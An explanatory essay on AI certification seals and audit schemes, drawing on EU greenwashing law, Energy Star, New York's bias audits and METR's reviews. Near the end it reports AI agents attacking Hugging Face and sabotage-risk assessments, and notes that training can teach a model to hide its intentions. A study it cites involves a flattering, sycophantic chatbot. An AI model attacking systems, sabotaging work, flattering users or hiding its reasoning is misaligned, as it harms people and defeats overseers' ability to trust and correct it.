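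The directive also bans generic claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate excellent environmental performance. National authorities and courts enforce the rules. Germany, for instance, put them into its law against unfair competition, according to EU Ecolabel's *EmpCo Directive to combat greenwashing*.

A second law, the Green Claims Directive, would have set rules for how companies prove a specific claim and required them to have it checked before using it. The Commission proposed it in March 2023. In June 2025 the Commission announced it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final round of negotiations was cancelled. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission then said it would withdraw the proposal only if the law still covered 30 million very small businesses.

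The proposed Green Claims Directive remained pending until 4 November 2026, when the Commission presented a work programme that withdrew 18 proposals, including the directive, according to *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026). Austria's business chamber, WKÖ (2026), welcomed the decision, saying the law would have meant enormous extra work for retailers. Gros (2026) had already pointed out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that, as a result, companies may not make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove that a claim is true.

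Most AI seals fall outside these rules. The directive covers only what businesses tell consumers, according to Travalyst's *Vedder ECGT Guidance Document* (2024), and companies mainly show AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to other companies. The directive is also limited to claims about environmental and social characteristics. It counts equal treatment and ethical commitments as social characteristics, so it might cover an "ethical AI" badge on a consumer app, but a court would have to decide.

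Several of its rules would suit AI seals anyway. A company may not make an environmental claim about a whole product when the claim is true of only one part. A developer that certifies eight of its ten agents and puts the seal on its home page misleads in the same way. A company also may not advertise a feature as special when the law requires it of every such product. By the same logic, a developer in Illinois shouldn't advertise its yearly audit as a sign of unusual care.

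AIUC would have a harder time meeting the rule on independent monitoring, because it owns the standard and its own team tests the agents. Under a rule like the EU's, the auditor or another outsider would probably have to run those tests.

### Who could own an AI mark and take it away

Nobody can withdraw the phrase "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" from the whole market. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and a certifier that loses its accreditation can keep issuing certificates. Somewhat like the plain letter K on kosher food, the phrase is harder to protect than a seal with a single legal owner.

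American trademark law has a special category for certification labels, called certification marks. Owners can lose a mark if they don't control its use, sell the products they certify, or refuse to certify a product that meets the standard. EU law likewise bars owners from supplying the kind of product that the mark certifies. A developer therefore couldn't own a certification mark and put it on its own models. A separate body founded by developers might be able to own the mark and certify their models, but it would still need their support, so it wouldn't be independent in practice despite being legally separate.

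AIUC is better placed in one way, because it doesn't make agents and would lose money if an agent it had certified and insured caused damage. But a company that earns money from a standard also benefits when more clients meet that standard.

eBay took badges away from more than half of the sellers who had them, while TRUSTe revoked two in about ten years. eBay could afford to be strict because it earned its money from sales on the site, whereas TRUSTe depended on fees from the companies it certified. An online marketplace for AI agents could run a badge as eBay does, using its own records of complaints and refunds. But the largest cloud companies run such marketplaces and also sell agents of their own, so they would have a reason to favour those.

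A label's owner can withdraw it more easily when the conditions for losing it are fixed in advance. In 2019 certifiers suspended the MSC certificates of the main mackerel fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, after the stock had fallen and countries had caught more than scientists advised. The fisheries lost a valuable label, but the certifiers could point to a published rule. An AI mark could lapse when a developer misses a quarterly test, replaces the underlying model without telling the certifier, or refuses access after an incident. The mark's owner would then find it much easier to be strict, because they would have to justify restoring the mark rather than taking it away.

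## Designing a seal that non-experts can read

People who don't read the report behind a seal decide how far to trust the product from the seal's name, symbol and perhaps colour. The seal works only if what they conclude is close to what the auditor tested.

People have trouble doing without a seal because they can learn little about an AI's reliability by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice from an AI over repeated conversations. They adjusted their reliance on it only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

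### Do AI labels raise trust?

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), an early study, surveyed 302 Swiss people. Each chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss seal with 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if each had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

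The study had no comparison group that gave both ratings without hearing about the label, so part of the rise may have come from participants guessing what the researchers expected. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by showing a label to only some participants. In its first two experiments, 128 and 232 participants imagined applying for a job through an AI system called MyJob. A "trustworthy AI" label raised trust in both experiments, and a version that listed seven principles raised it more than a plain one.

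Those participants came mostly from social media. The third experiment is more convincing because it used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population. The label raised trust by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was about the same whether the stakes were high or low.

Other researchers have found almost no effect. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing a €100,000 inheritance through an online bank. One group had an AI adviser with no quality assurance, a second had one certified by TÜV, a third had one with a mathematical proof that it respected clients' preferences, and a fourth had a human adviser. Trust in the three AI advisers averaged 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, respectively, and the average investments were about €52,000, €54,000 and €56,000. All these differences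 could be due to chance.

The studies may disagree partly because they described certification differently to participants. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the TÜV certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. De Almeida and colleagues told theirs that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, and added no such warning. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, a developer will win fewer customers with a seal that states its limits than with a vague one.

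### Trusting the right systems

A label that makes people trust every AI system more is good for sales but may be bad for the public. Trust is calibrated when people rely on sound systems and avoid unsound ones. One way to measure this is the gap between the share of people who rely on a sound system and the share who rely on an unsound one. If people have nothing but the seal to go on,

*gap = (s − u) × (a − b)*

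where *s* and *u* are the shares of sound and unsound systems that get the seal, and *a* and *b* are the shares of people who rely on a system with and without it.

Suppose 90% of sound systems and 10% of unsound ones have the seal, and that 70% of people rely on a system with the seal and 50% on one without it. Reliance is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percentage points higher for sound systems than for unsound ones. If a better design raises reliance on sealed systems to 90% and reliance on unsealed ones stays at 50%, the gap doubles to 32 points.

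Now suppose a lax certifier gives the seal to 90% of sound systems and 90% of unsound ones. The gap is zero however persuasive the design is. The better design also does harm, because 86% of people would rely on an unsound system, compared with 50% without a seal.

The experiments above measured only the effect of the label on trust (*a* − *b*). The AI systems were imaginary, so participants could not be right or wrong to trust them. This is clearest in Pfeuffer (2026), *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*. A hundred people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, most of them with a red, yellow or green light for trustworthiness. Trust followed the colours closely, although Pfeuffer had assigned them at random.

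To measure calibration, researchers need to know how good the systems are. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay people judged an AI's classifications of skin lesions in 15 cases. The researchers compared these judgements with the AI's actual performance and paid a bonus for accurate estimates, so participants gained nothing by being too trusting or too suspicious. A certifier could test a seal the same way, by putting it on a mix of systems that its auditors had already passed and failed.

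A seal also affects how people judge products that don't have it. In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, people who had just seen a labelled system rated an unlabelled one 3.9 out of 7 for competence and reliability, compared with 4.2 among people who had seen no label. The lower rating helps people judge more accurately if most systems without the seal are unsound, but it is unfair to a careful start-up that can't afford an audit.

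### A pass mark

The simplest format is a mark that a product either has or lacks. American refrigerators carry a compulsory label with detailed energy costs, and the more efficient ones can also carry the Energy Star mark. *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (Houde, 2014) found three kinds of buyer. Some would pay far more for the mark than the energy savings were worth. Others paid attention to electricity costs but not to the mark, and the rest seemed to ignore both. Houde estimated that imperfect information cost buyers $12 to $17 per refrigerator.

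The first group used the mark in place of the energy data. A buyer who looks only for the mark can't tell a certified fridge that costs $45 a year to run from one that costs $60. The published version, Houde (2018), *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, notes that the mark may also lead some buyers to start thinking about energy, so the mark's overall effect on energy use is unclear.

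An AI pass mark would have the same weakness. Readers who want more detail need to be able to find it quickly, so that the mark doesn't become their only source.

### Grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade card in the window. *The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Leslie and Jin, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and the number of people who went to hospital with food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Campaigners for simple labels have cited that fall ever since.

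The health result is now in serious doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that it did not hold up with better data and methods. The study used more than five times as much hospital data, covering 1983 to 2009. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history, caused mainly by eggs, had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards even without the cards.

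In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a clear decline compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether grading in one county could have cut illness by 20% across the region at once. So the cards may have changed where people ate without preventing much illness.

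Grades can carry information. In Britain, hygiene scores are associated with bacterial contamination in food samples from the same businesses, according to research described in barfblog's *Make it mandatory*. But a grade also depends on who gives it. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021) found wide differences in strictness between inspectors in and around Seattle. It recommends ranking restaurants on their average results over up to four inspections, so that a grade depends less on one inspector. If several certifiers graded AI systems, a B from one could easily mean the same as an A from another.

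The European energy label shows how a grade can mislead even when every measurement is right. After the EU added classes above A, its rules barred new fridges below A+ from sale, so A+ sounded excellent but was the worst class a shop could stock. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) found that German consumers choosing between televisions gave energy efficiency less weight when the label included the extra classes than when it ran from A to G. When the EU went back to the A to G scale, some unchanged fridges fell from A+++ to C. An AI grade would need a year beside it, because a model graded B in 2028 might be better than one graded A in 2026.

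If displaying a grade is voluntary, a developer that received a red light would do better to show nothing, because Pfeuffer's participants rated products with no label about the same as products with a yellow one. Los Angeles avoided this problem by making restaurants display their cards. Unless a law or an online marketplace can force AI developers to display bad grades, readers will see only the good ones and would learn nearly as much from a simple pass mark.

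### A facts panel

A panel like the nutrition table on food gives separate results for privacy, accuracy and security instead of forcing them into one score, so readers can decide what matters to them. But some people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) warned that users may find technical measurements overwhelming or dull.

A short panel can still be better than a full report. In the *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) study, 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public, wrote an email for or against a proposed AI system. Those given a one-page card of risks and benefits finished faster and wrote better emails than those given the full assessment. However, they had to read the card to do the task, and someone booking a dental appointment through an AI agent has no similar reason to read a panel.

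Readers may also understand a warning and ignore it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to the same chatbot, which tended to flatter its users. One group saw a permanent banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". Warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A certifier therefore can't make a weak product safe to certify by listing its faults on the seal.

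The best compromise for AI is probably a seal showing that a model passed a test for one named property, with a sentence describing the test and a link to a panel of results. Readers in a hurry would get a narrow but true claim, and those who want more detail could use the results to compare products.

### When one good quality stands for all of them

A seal has a halo when people take approval of one property as approval of the whole product. Shoppers who assume kosher food is also safer make this mistake. WebTrust, an early internet seal, covered an online shop's business and security practices. Houston and Taylor (1999), whose work Tausch and colleagues describe, found that the seal made customers expect better products.

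AI labels are open to the same error. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label's four headings. Eleven said the criteria under "security" matched what they had expected, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment and price discrimination. Some worried that a label without any measure of accuracy could lead to "blind trust".

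De Almeida and colleagues' results suggest that a label's halo effect can extend to an AI's motives. When people saw the label, scores rose on a trust scale that included the statement that MyJob, a hiring program, "cares about my well-being", which no audit could have established.

Pfeuffer's labels changed people's views of products but not of the brands that made them. Participants saw each brand only once before the labels disappeared, so a familiar company that displayed a seal for years might benefit more.

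A certifier can make people less likely to read too much into a seal by naming what it tested instead of using broad words such as "trustworthy", "safe" and "responsible". It should also name the most important thing it did not test. It can find out what that is by showing people a draft of the seal and asking what they think it covers.

### Why a few careful readers can be enough

Not everyone has to check a seal, just as most people who buy kosher food rely on a small group of vigilant shoppers. Suppose 2,000 people see a seal on an AI agent, but the certificate covers an older version of the agent. If 1% of them look up the certificate, and each of these 20 people has a 10% chance of noticing the mismatch, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

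With only 100 readers, one person would look, and the chance of someone noticing the fault would be 10%. Readers therefore protect popular products much more than specialised ones, so the certifier has to do more of the checking itself for specialised products. The calculation also assumes that readers notice independently and that an outsider can see the fault, as with a wrong version number.

The careful few might include insurers, journalists, security researchers and corporate buyers. They need four things:

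- **A named certifier.** Readers can't judge an anonymous seal. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not increase trust in an AI system, but did so among people who trusted the institution that issued them.
- **A link to the scope and date.** It should lead to the entry for that exact product and version, since a certifier's home page is no help in spotting a mismatch.
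- **A public register.** Besides listing every audit from its start, it should keep suspended and expired certificates.
- **A complaint route.** Complaints that reach only the certifier may lead nowhere, as they did at TRUSTe. They should also go to whoever supervises the certifier, and the register should show how many there were and what happened.

A quick response also protects trust in the seal. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that users easily lose trust in such labels if they come across mistakes.

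### Security labels for connected devices

Governments have already tried to create such seals for cameras, routers and other internet-connected devices. People who buy these devices face a problem similar to that of AI customers, because they can't see whether a device is secure, and its software may change after they buy it.

Singapore launched its cybersecurity labelling scheme in 2020, and 870 products had earned a label by mid-February 2026, according to the digital ministry's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (MDDI, 2026). The label has four levels, shown as stars. Manufacturers declare that their products meet the first two, and laboratories test products for the upper two. A buyer who compares two stars with four may not realise that the difference partly reflects how thoroughly the products were checked. The proposed AI Assurance Levels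 carry the same risk.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* publicly lists each product's level, issue date and expiry date. One TP-Link router, for example, has a Level 1 label that runs for three years, from February 2026 to February 2029, which would be too long for an AI agent.

Singapore has also made part of the scheme compulsory. Every home router on sale must reach Level 1, which requires unique default passwords and software updates. The minimum will rise to Level 2 by the end of 2027, according to CAICT (2026), a Chinese research academy. Singapore has agreements with Finland, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan to recognise each other's labels. Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels* (2026) reports that the agreement with Japan took effect on 1 June 2026. Such agreements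 spare manufacturers from applying repeatedly, but they also make a label only as reliable as the weakest scheme in the group.

The United States has moved much more slowly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the US Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024. The label combines a shield with a code that buyers can scan for details such as how long the manufacturer will supply security updates. By January, the FCC (2026) had conditionally approved 11 organisations to issue the label and chosen UL Solutions to lead them.

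But the FCC had paused the programme in June 2025 over UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China, and UL stepped down that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a Biden White House cybersecurity official, had objected that the FCC could simply require UL to test outside China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026). In April 2026 the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance to replace UL, but it still had to finalise how the programme would work.

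An AI scheme could face a similar delay, and few organisations are qualified to run one. A standard owner should settle its rules on foreign ties and other conflicts of interest before it appoints an organisation to run the scheme, and have a second one ready to take over.

### What an AI seal could say

A seal for the billing agent from the earlier example would appear in the chat window, where customers use the agent, rather than on the company's home page.

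| Words on the seal | What they are for |
|---|---|
| "Customer privacy: passed" | Gives hurried readers one narrow claim instead of a general promise of safety |
| "Billing agent 2.1 revealed no customer's data to anyone else in 900 hostile tests, January 2027" | Identifies the version and the evidence, and doesn't promise that a leak is impossible |
| "We did not test whether its answers are correct" | Counters the mistake that customers are most likely to make |
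| "Tested by", followed by the certifier's name and its supervisor's | Shows whose reputation is at stake and who can discipline the certifier |
| "Ends 30 April 2027, or sooner if the model or tools change" | Lets anyone spot an expired seal, and tells the firm which changes need a new test |
| "Check this seal or report a problem", with a link | Leads to the register entry, the full results and the complaint form |

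The certifier should host the seal's image so that it can remove the seal from the chat window on the day a certificate lapses. It should put the level of assurance in the register, with an explanation, and leave it off the seal, because customers would probably read a number from 1 to 4 as a score for the agent.

Before using the seal, the certifier could show it to 200 ordinary customers and ask whether they think anyone has checked that the agent's answers about bills are right. This sample would estimate the share who misunderstand the seal to within about 7 percentage points. If half said yes, the certifier should rewrite the seal, even if everything on it is true.

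## Checking whether a certification scheme works

Even a seal that customers understand will mislead them if the certifier passes unsound products. Outsiders rarely see an audit, but they can often find out how many applicants a certifier refuses, what it charges and what happened to the products it passed. This information can expose a hollow scheme, though any of it can also mislead.

### Signs of a hollow scheme

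A certifier that almost never refuses an applicant or withdraws a certificate deserves suspicion, as TRUSTe did when it revoked only two seals in about ten years. But the refusal rate also depends on who applies. Suppose two certifiers each examine 100 AI agents and refuse five. If the first examined only five unsound agents, it may have caught them all, but if the second examined 50, it certified at least 45 of them. A certifier may also refuse few applicants because it helps them repair faults before the formal audit, as AIUC does.

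The reasons for refusals are more informative than the refusal rate. A certifier that turns applicants away only for missing paperwork may never have found a fault in a product. Certifiers for Energy Star, the American energy-efficiency label, must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) which products they reviewed and found ineligible, so the agency can compare certifiers.

Results crowded just inside the limit suggest that someone adjusted them, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. But an honest developer that has to keep harmful answers below 2% may also stop working on the problem at 1.9%, because further improvement costs money and earns it nothing. Dishonest auditors can avoid the pattern by inventing better results. Independent retests can distinguish these cases, because adjusted or invented results will change when someone else takes the measurements.

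Another warning sign in Gujarat was audits priced below the cost of the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the cheapest audit of a frontier developer would cost roughly $300,000, so a certifier charging $30,000 should be able to explain the difference. It might have automated most of the tests, or donors might be paying, as they do at METR. A high price is little evidence of a thorough audit, since a certifier can charge a lot and do nothing. It's better to ask how many days the auditors worked and what they did.

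Incidents among certified products are closer to what readers care about, but comparing raw counts can be misleading. If certified agents leak data 20 times in a year over 40 million conversations, and uncertified agents leak data 10 times over 10 million, the certified agents leak half as often per conversation. Certified companies may also report more incidents because their certifier requires it. For rare disasters, a year without incidents is almost no evidence that certification works.

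Back-checks are the best of these signs because someone repeats the measurement. But they can make a scheme look better than it is when most applicants are honest. If 98 of every 100 products would meet the standard anyway, back-checks would confirm about 98% of approvals even if the certifier approved everything without looking. Testing whether the scheme would stop a dishonest applicant requires someone to try to cheat it.

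### Twenty products that didn't exist

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star in 2009 and 2010. The EPA and the Department of Energy then ran the label together, and manufacturers mostly supplied their own energy data. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logos before they had any approved products.

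The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products, with invented data that met the criteria on paper. Energy Star certified 15, refused two and hadn't answered about the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, probably because an automated system found the energy figures plausible and nobody read the description. Another approved product, a "room air cleaner", was pictured on its website as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it.

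Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials refused two of these, a light bulb and a ventilating fan. For the fan, they asked the testing organisation that GAO had named and learned that it had never tested the product. They approved the third, an air cleaner, after the fake company confirmed by email that it met a safety standard, without asking the laboratory. They hadn't answered about the fourth, a string of decorative lights. Of the 16 products that needed no verification, they approved 14 and refused none.

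GAO's test showed that a dishonest company could easily get the Energy Star label and that buyers relied on it. Real businesses contacted two of the fake companies to place orders. The test can't show how common fraud was, because it used only twenty hand-picked products. GAO also didn't test Energy Star's checks on products already in shops, which an imaginary product can never reach.

The EPA accepted the findings but pointed out that 98% of the certified products tested in a 2009 review had met the requirements, according to Builder's *Government Fortifies Energy Star Product Testing*. Both results could be right. Most real manufacturers were apparently submitting products that complied, so the label was fairly accurate even though almost nothing prevented a noncompliant product from being certified. Such a label can quickly become less accurate once cheats notice how weak the checks are.

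Under rules introduced in 2011, manufacturers must have new products tested in an EPA-recognised laboratory, and a recognised certifier reviews the data before the product can carry the label, as ENERGY STAR's *December 2nd General CB Training Presentation* explained to certifiers. The certifiers also retest some products after they go on sale.

*ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (EPA, 2024) reports 94% compliance for 2023, when 1,218 models were retested and the EPA disqualified 74. Lamps, light fittings and decorative lights accounted for 132 of the tests and 45 of the disqualifications, a rate of about a third. All other products accounted for 1,086 tests and 29 disqualifications, a rate of less than 3%. These percentages are rough because some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year. Still, a shopper choosing a light bulb had much less reason to trust the label than one choosing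 a fridge, and the EPA has put some bulb makers under closer supervision because so many of their products were disqualified.

The fall from 98% to 94% doesn't show that products got worse. According to ENERGY STAR, the EPA can nominate up to half of the models a certifier retests each year, and the certifier picks the rest at random. If the agency nominates models it suspects, the failure rate will be higher than in a random sample. But the certifiers who approve products also run the retests, so they have some reason not to find too many faults. In Gujarat, by contrast, people from outside the audit firms did the back-checks.

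### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest-running compulsory audit of commercial AI. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool has had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

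The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

*impact ratio for women = (40/100) ÷ (50/100) = 0.8.*

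If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

The federal agencies that enforce American employment discrimination law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it might then be sued under another law.

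Missing data can also change the result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.84. Another 50 applicants don't state their sex, and 10 of them advance. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 52 out of 150 and the ratio would fall to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits and found that most reported no ratios below 0.8. When the researchers accounted for missing data, they found that many of the tools could have fallen below 0.8.

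### Who decides whether the law applies

Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that weights the tool's score at 45% and a recruiter's opinion at 55% could conclude that the law doesn't apply, while another employer using the same software with the weights reversed would need an audit.

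For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have hidden the audit in an obscure part of their website. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit broke the law or didn't need one. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for other kinds of jobs.

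The audits that employers published looked excellent, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The researchers couldn't find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

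An employer with a bad result may save money by not publishing it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost far more. Good published results are therefore weak evidence that hiring tools are fair.

The city's enforcement did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, though several may have been at the same company.

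The department mostly waited for complaints, many of which couldn't reach it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. A journalist who saw only the city's own figures, with one problem in 32 reviews and few complaints, might have thought the law was working well. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

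### What a sample can prove

The city could learn much more from back-checks on a random sample of audits. Suppose someone recalculates 20 audits from the employers' original records and finds three false passes. The best estimate is that 15% of all the audits are false passes, but the 95% range runs from about 3% to 38%. If the true rate were 3%, about one sample in 40 would still contain three or more false passes, and if it were 38%, about one in 40 would contain three or fewer.

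That range includes both a fairly good scheme and a terrible one, so it would justify more checks but not closing the scheme down. Finding 30 failures in 200 checks would give the same 15% estimate but narrow the range to about 10% to 21%.

A clean sample, meaning one with no false passes, still leaves some doubt. If 5% of audits were false passes, the chance of finding none in 60 checks would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Sixty clean checks rule out rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Twenty clean checks rule out rates above roughly 15%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%.

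These calculations assume that a back-check catches every false pass. If it catches only half, 60 clean checks rule out only false-pass rates above about 10%. They also assume a random draw from a complete list. If employers choose which audits to publish, even a perfect sample of the published ones reveals nothing about the rest.

Hiring tools suit this method well. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of checks, so 60 checks are about as informative for 20,000 tools as for 2,000. The calculation is also the same for every tool, and repeating it takes little work once the checker has the records. But New York has no list to sample from. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city keeps no public collection, and they noticed that employers often replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. They recommend a central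 archive. It would need to include the tools that employers consider exempt, and the employers' reasons, so that a sample of those decisions could be checked too.

### When there are only six developers

Sampling works badly for frontier developers. If a second team repeated all six audits of the companies in the White House accord and found no false passes, the result would rule out only false-pass rates above about 39% in similar future audits. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes the six audits are independent. A few organisations do most of this work with similar methods, so the original auditor and the second team could both miss the same hidden ability in all six cases.

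A supervisor can learn more by examining one audit in depth. A different team would re-examine the raw evidence behind the audit's most important conclusion and see whether it reaches the same verdict. The original auditors might repeat their own mistakes. METR tentatively planned to repeat its early 2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI late that year. That would be a good way to track how the companies' risks are changing, but not to check METR's own work.

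An incident gives investigators a known failure to examine, which is more useful than a sample. They can check whether the last audit included the failed safeguard in its scope, whether the auditor tested it, and whether the test was any good. The certifier needs a wider scope if the audit excluded the safeguard, and better tests if the auditor tested the safeguard and passed it.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and two independent organisations published reports on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, concentrating on about a week of the agents' activity. METR acknowledged that its scope excluded earlier incidents in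 training and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The report is therefore useful evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had outlined a fuller investigation in July that could take weeks or months. It would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

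Serious incidents are rare, so investigators should also study near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect near misses along with accidents. A frontier developer might have dozens of cases a year in which a safeguard only just stopped a model. An auditor could sample these at random if the developer recorded them all.

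### Questions to ask, in order

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems by their scope, the auditor's independence and powers, professional standards, and what happens after the audit. A buyer, regulator or journalist can turn these into questions about a certification scheme. The questions below start with those that take a few minutes to answer and can make the rest unnecessary.

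1. Does the certificate cover the property, product and use that matter to the reader?
2. Does it apply to the current version?
3. What did the auditor test, and what did they take on trust?
4. Who chose and paid the auditor, and were there earlier attempts?
5. Who could change or block the published findings?
6. Has this certifier refused or withdrawn certificates, and for what reasons?
7. Has anyone independent repeated a sample of its work or tried to fool it?
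8. What happens if the certificate turns out to be wrong?

A buyer who gets a "no" to either of the first two questions can skip the rest. Regulators can often demand the records behind questions 6 and 7. Journalists usually can't, but they can report that a certifier declined to answer.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an outside review rather than a certificate, but it is a good test of the list because it describes its process in unusual detail. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and METR agreed that the risk was low.

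The claim is narrow (question 1), so a hospital or a bank would learn little from it about everyday reliability. It doesn't cover political bias, for example, or whether the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. It also covers only Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and sufficiently similar models (question 2). Anthropic wrote a separate sabotage report for Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed the following March, and that later review is the relevant one for a company using Opus 4.6.

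METR saw the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic review of it, sample data and written answers to a list of questions (question 3). It hoped to check those answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one when it published. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models. It drew on its own earlier tests of Claude models, but mostly examined the case Anthropic had made.

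METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

Anthropic supplied the material and took part in several rounds of revision, while METR takes no payment from AI companies (question 4). METR discloses that an earlier version of its review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant. A falling count could mean that an auditor gave in to its client, but METR says that Anthropic addressed many of the points, and the published text includes the remaining disagreements.

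Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication (question 5) and made no changes. METR understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve the conclusions. METR also judged the redactions Anthropic made to its own report reasonable, but readers can't check that judgment themselves.

The best evidence on question 6 is METR's later criticism of Anthropic's report on automated research. Among other faults, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR rejected Anthropic's argument but, based on other evidence, still agreed that the risk was very low.

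The answers to the last two questions are weaker. Anthropic's internal team reviewed the same risk report, but the METR document describes no outside team that repeated METR's own work. METR recommended further tests and better incident tracking, but set no deadline and named no consequence for ignoring the advice.

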